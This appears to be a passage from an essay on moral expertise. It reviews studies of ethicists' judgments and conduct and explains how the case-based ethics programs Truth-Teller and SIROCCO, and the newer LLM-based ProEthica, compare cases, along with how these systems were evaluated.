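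Later work has found a similar pattern with other biases. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that further studies have confirmed the order effects. It introduces a study in which Horvath and Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists showed some of the biases too, but had a slight advantage over the laypeople.

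These findings limit any claim that ethicists' verdicts are more reliable, which Keefer and Ashley's comparisons had not measured. They have less bearing on what the ethicists did better in the 2001 study. In the trolley problem, the bystander at the switch has no professional role, and the scenario rules out the third option that an experienced reasoner would look for. An ethicist whose judgments about trolley cases are unreliable could still be good at noticing that a hospital has a fund for free care. No one has tested whether the order of cases would also sway ethicists working on professional problems.

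### Judgment and conduct

People may not act on their moral judgments, even when those judgments are stable and well argued. The student who would accept being fired over the hip material was answering an interviewer, and the participants in 1996 were writing about what other people should do. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues have studied ethicists' behavior separately, and Rini writes that the results appear to show that professional moral philosophers behave no better than ordinary people.

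According to *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Rationalist Delusion*, classic ethics texts from before the 20th century seem to go missing from libraries more often than comparable texts on other subjects. This is indirect evidence of how ethicists behave, since students also borrow such books. In another study, researchers asked people at a 2007 philosophy conference how ethicists behave compared with other philosophers and with non-academics of similar background. Their answers depend on ethicists' reputation as well as their behavior. Neither study conflicts with Keefer and Ashley's findings, because a person can be skilled at identifying the duties in a case and still neglect their own.

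## The computer programs Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

While studying human reasoners with Keefer, Ashley was also building programs with Bruce McLaren, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh. The programs use case-based reasoning, an approach in artificial intelligence that solves a problem by retrieving stored cases and comparing them with the new one. A programmer has to specify what makes two cases alike, whereas a casuist can leave some of the comparison to judgment.

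### What Truth-Teller starts from

Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. It works from a structured description of each dilemma rather than a story. The description identifies the person who must decide, the person who would hear the truth, and anyone else affected. It also covers how these people are related, what the decision-maker could do, and the reasons for each action. The program's catalogue groups about 80 relationships under broader types, such as relationships of high trust. The program sorts reasons under four headings based on the philosopher Sissela Bok's book on lying: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm.

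In the main example that McLaren and Ashley use, Victor is a young lawyer with his own business. A client needs a complex transaction of a kind he has never handled, and he must decide whether to admit this. Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit. The program receives these reasons:

| | Victor | Terry |
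|---|---|---|
| For telling the truth | The client's right to information about the service; the client's right to know of his inexperience; avoiding unknown future harm to the client; winning goodwill that may benefit him later | Setting the children an example of honesty; fairness to the other teams under the rules |
| For staying silent | Money; professional status | Competitive advantage; sparing Sammie distress |

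### From matching reasons to an argument

In the first phase, alignment, the program matches reasons across the two cases. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the opposing players in Terry's case are entitled to a game played by the rules. These reasons differ, but the program pairs them because both fall under fairness. Terry's wish to set an example for children has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a difference.

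The second phase, qualification, labels each reason with features that make it stronger or weaker. The client depends on Victor as a professional adviser, so the program rates his reason to disclose his inexperience high for trust and duty. It rates Terry's reason to be fair to opposing players only average on both. The two reasons are otherwise equal, since each is altruistic, has an ethical principle behind it, and involves consequences of average gravity.

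Under McLaren and Ashley's rule, one reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it is ahead on at least one of the other features (trust, duty, altruism and principle) and behind on none of them. Victor's reason is therefore stronger than Terry's. The second condition makes it unnecessary to decide how much trust is worth a given amount of altruism, but it can't rank two reasons when each is ahead on a different feature. Read literally, the rule can even rank each of two reasons above the other, if one has more critical consequences and the other involves more trust.

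Qualification also compares whole actions. Both of Terry's reasons for speaking up rest on principles, such as the principle that people should follow the rules of a game, but one of Victor's reasons, the hope of future goodwill, does not.

In the third phase, marshaling, the program selects what to present. It first assigns the pair to one of five types, depending on whether the cases share reasons for both actions, for one or for neither, and on whether the possible consequences are similarly critical. Victor's and Terry's cases share reasons for both actions, so the program presents the similarities before the differences.

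The program selects differently when it compares Victor with Josh. A murderer who has killed two of his three ex-wives asks Josh where the third lives. The program begins with the threat to her life, classifies the dilemmas as difficult to compare, and lists Victor's less critical reasons without arguing about which man has the better case for honesty.

The last phase, interpretation, turns the selected material into English. The text on Victor and Terry presents an argument in each direction. Victor has the stronger case for telling the truth because of the trust between lawyer and client. Terry has the stronger case because children may learn from his honesty, he would probably gain little by staying silent, and his reasons are principled and altruistic. The text does not weigh the two arguments against each other or recommend what either man should do.

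Some of these arguments depend on what the person describing the case chose to include. Terry's reasons for honesty count as purely altruistic only because the description lists no selfish one. If it had mentioned that Terry feared punishment if the league found out later, the program could not have made that argument. One objection to casuistry is that someone has to interpret the cases, and in Truth-Teller most of the interpretation happens before the program runs.

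### How five ethicists graded the comparisons

McLaren and Ashley asked five professional ethicists to grade Truth-Teller's texts as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. The first experiment used twenty comparisons of randomly selected pairs of cases. McLaren and Ashley mixed in two texts written by people, one by a graduate student in medical ethics and one by a law professor. The ethicists knew that people had written some of the texts, but not how many or which. In the second experiment, the ethicists graded five comparisons, each between Victor's case and a different one. All scores were out of 10.

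| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller, 20 random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| People, 2 texts | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Truth-Teller, Victor and five other cases | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

One of the human texts had the highest average on every measure. The other averaged 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8, and two of the program's twenty texts scored higher on all three. McLaren and Ashley found this encouraging, but they acknowledged that two human texts were too few and that the people and the program had not compared the same pairs. They concluded that Truth-Teller's comparisons were mostly reasonable, though not as good as people's.

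They attributed the higher scores in the second experiment partly to the graders' better understanding of the task. Someone who sees Victor compared with Terry and then with Josh can tell that the program changes its approach to suit each pair, which is hard to notice in unrelated comparisons. But the graders also gave one set of scores for all five texts, so a weak comparison may have mattered less.

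In written comments, several graders objected that Truth-Teller never posed "what if" questions. It took the facts as fixed and did not examine how changing them would affect the argument. Considering such changes was one of the habits that distinguished the graduate students in the 1996 experiment. Graders also questioned some of the broader matches. One doubted that Victor's interest in money and his interest in professional status should be connected merely as "producing benefit".

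The paper's acknowledgments name five people who took part in the evaluation, including Keefer and Carson Strong. Strong's procedure was one of the models for the project, and Keefer would soon publish with Ashley, so the graders were not complete outsiders. They still scored the human texts well above the program's average.

### The Board's opinions and the meaning of a principle

Someone has to give Truth-Teller both cases, whereas McLaren's next program, SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes), searches a collection for cases relevant to a new one. It covers engineering ethics, where a professional body had been publishing decisions for decades.

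That body is the Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). According to NSPE's *Trusty Guide Helps Students Find Their Way on the Ethical Path*, the society published general canons and rules in 1946 and created the Board in 1954 to answer the many engineers who asked how these applied to particular circumstances. The Board has seven licensed members, appointed by the society's president, and has issued nearly 650 advisory opinions.

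The engineers' requests illustrate a difficulty central to McLaren's (2003) *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*. The NSPE code's principle that engineers must hold public safety paramount does not settle how serious a danger must be before an engineer takes it to someone with authority over the client. An intensional definition would list the general conditions under which the principle applies, but McLaren considers it difficult, perhaps impossible, to write such definitions precisely enough for a program to apply principles like this one by deduction.

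When experts explain a decision, they often link a principle to particular facts. An opinion might connect the safety principle to an engineer who knew about a structural defect and a client who refused to repair it. Each link is an example of what the principle covers, and together the links form an extensional definition, which defines the principle by the cases to which experts have applied it. McLaren calls this "operationalizing" the principle. McLaren and Ashley (2000) report in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases* that they arrived at this hypothesis after studying hundreds of professional ethics opinions.

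Defining vague words by a list of past applications has some of the strengths and weaknesses of casuistry. It gives the words a meaning without requiring anyone to foresee every situation. But, as with hard-core casuistry, the list cannot settle a new case without some standard of similarity. It can also become outdated. The Board's early opinions emphasized advertising and competitive bidding, but changes in antitrust and free-speech law led it to focus on matters such as competence, whistleblowing and public safety. A program that gave all the opinions equal authority could recommend a precedent from a period when the profession followed different rules.

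The opinions are also relevant to the prediction that Ashley and Keefer tested in 1996, when even the graduate students seldom mentioned other cases. The experts who write the Board's opinions for their profession openly cite past cases, and SIROCCO uses these citations. The experts have a particular reason to cite precedents, because part of the Board's job is to be consistent with earlier rulings. It is unclear from the citations whether the precedents guided the Board's decision or whether its members looked for them afterwards.

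### How SIROCCO finds relevant cases

*Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (McLaren and Ashley, 1999) describes a limited language for encoding cases, designed to be expressive enough for a wide range of ethics problems. Two people could describe the same facts differently, and the program might then fail to detect the similarity, so a web tool helped people enter cases and keep their descriptions reasonably consistent. McLaren and Ashley also tested how sensitive the first phase of retrieval was to small variations in a description.

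Retrieval has two stages and uses structural mapping, which compares both the facts in each case and how they relate to one another. Suppose an engineer finds a dangerous crack and reports it to the building's owner, who then asks her to keep quiet. In another case, the owner asks for confidentiality first, and the engineer agrees before she finds the crack. The two stories contain almost the same people, events and words, but the order of events shows that only the second engineer has made a promise that conflicts with her duty to protect the public.

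SIROCCO suggests code provisions and past cases. Sometimes no stored case is a good match, and McLaren and Ashley (2001) concluded that the program should then report that it lacks the knowledge to advise. They added three rules, based on how its matching works, to identify such situations. In their experiments, the rules could improve the program's advice overall.

McLaren's main test was an ablation experiment, in which a researcher removes one component of a system to see how much it contributed. He compared SIROCCO with a version that lacked the information linking principles to facts, and the full version was better at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant. SIROCCO also outperformed a program that searched the full text of cases. The abstracts of the 2000 and 2003 papers report these results without scores, so they do not show how large the advantage was.

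The ablation is better evidence for extensional definition than the comparison with the full-text program, because the two versions of SIROCCO differ in the information at issue. SIROCCO had several advantages over the full-text program, including descriptions in a language built for the task, and any of them might have helped. Neither comparison shows that engineers or ethicists think as SIROCCO does, since links between principles and facts could help the program find precedents even if people find them another way.

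### What both programs leave to people

Neither program outputs a verdict on a case. McLaren and Ashley intended SIROCCO to help engineers and students analyze new cases, so its users must read the suggested opinions and decide whether their resemblance to the new case is important. Truth-Teller produces arguments about which of two cases is stronger, but an argument that Victor has more reason than Terry to be honest doesn't show whether Victor has enough reason.

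Neither program carries out all of Strong's procedure. McLaren and Ashley present Truth-Teller as making the kind of comparison needed for the last step, but it does not search for a paradigm case to support each option. SIROCCO does search for cases, but its cases come from engineering, so the two programs could not simply be combined.

The programs also leave out much of what the ethicists did well in the 2001 study, such as proposing practical alternatives when obligations conflicted. Truth-Teller's descriptions can include an alternative action, for example that a son who knows of his father's affair could speak to his father before deciding whether to tell his mother. But the program can take account of this option only if a person has thought of it and entered it.

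### Did the comparison study shape the programs?

McLaren and Ashley described Truth-Teller in 1995, and the first report of Ashley and Keefer's experiment on expert reasoning appeared in 1996. The program already gave extra weight to duties that arise from professional relationships, so that feature cannot have come from the published finding that graduate students relied on role-specific obligations.

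Besides Ashley, Keefer and McLaren also contributed to both projects. Keefer took part in the evaluation of Truth-Teller, and McLaren and Ashley planned to review the evaluators' criticisms before developing the next version. Ashley and Keefer thank McLaren for helping them decide how to categorize and present the data from the experiment. McLaren, who helped build the program, therefore had some influence on how they reported the human results. They also write that they will try to adapt Truth-Teller to model the different strategies, so it did not yet do this in 1996.

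Influence is more plausible for SIROCCO, which came later. McLaren finished his dissertation in 1999, too early to draw on the published 2001 article but late enough to use the 1996 results. Ashley and Keefer had argued that role-specific obligations get their meaning from typical situations, and SIROCCO similarly interprets principles through the facts of decided cases. But McLaren and Ashley trace their hypothesis to the professional opinions they studied, and the idea could also have come from casuistry or Ashley's earlier work on legal argument.

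McLaren's later citations suggest the same conclusion. *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (McLaren, 2006) discusses two case-based programs in detail, and a 2011 book chapter has the same title. The chapter's reference list includes Strong, Bok, and Jonsen and Toulmin, but nothing by Keefer. It also includes a 2001 paper by Goldin, Ashley and Pinkus on computer support for teaching ethics, so McLaren did not simply leave out educational research by Ashley and his colleagues. The experiment could still have influenced the programs through conversation, since Ashley worked on both projects. But the documented connection is an exchange of help between colleagues with similar ideas, and there is no comparable evidence that the experiment's findings determined how either program worked.

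### ProEthica

Christopher Rauch and Rosina Weber at Drexel University are developing a system that builds on McLaren's 2003 approach. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) describes how the system uses large language models to extract the parts of a case from ordinary text, whereas people had to encode cases for SIROCCO in a special language. There are nine kinds of parts: roles, principles, obligations, states, resources, actions, events, capabilities and constraints. An ontology, a formal set of definitions of these concepts and their relations, restricts what the language model may enter for each kind. The system then looks for similar Board precedents.

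Rauch and Weber demonstrate the system on the Board's Case 24-2, about an engineer's use of artificial intelligence. The system makes three passes through the text, extracting first the people and their circumstances, then the principles and duties, and then the sequence of events. A user checks each pass and in this example changed several definitions and one causal link. The system then identified two tensions between principles, one of them between efficiency and competence, and two conflicts between obligations. It also listed five alternatives that the engineer had not pursued, such as hiring a specialist or declining the project. Finally, it produced an interactive timeline with decision points and a comparison with 23 similar precedents.

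The list of alternatives goes beyond what McLaren's programs produced. However, the text of Case 24-2 included the Board's analysis and conclusions as well as the facts. Identifying a conflict in a document that already discusses the ethics is easier than noticing it in the bare facts, as Keefer and Ashley's participants had to. Rauch and Weber say that decided cases make it possible to validate the system, but their paper is a worked example without accuracy scores or ratings by ethicists.

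Rauch (2025) was more optimistic about performance in an earlier paper, *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, but also gave no figures. He reported that in initial tests ProEthica retrieved relevant precedents and followed professional standards more closely than a language model alone. He was still preparing a systematic comparison with experts' annotations, and he planned pilot studies of whether practitioners found the system usable and trustworthy. Like McLaren's programs, ProEthica is meant to assist professional judgment, although Rauch and Weber want it to help ethics committees determine whether a professional acted ethically.

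A convincing test would give ProEthica only the facts of a case and compare its analysis with the Board's. The case would have to be recent, because the Board's opinions are public and a language model may have learned the older ones in training. The test should also include a current language model without the ontology or precedents. Rauch's argument for adding them relies partly on reviews from 2023 and 2024 that found language models inconsistent, and the models have improved greatly since.
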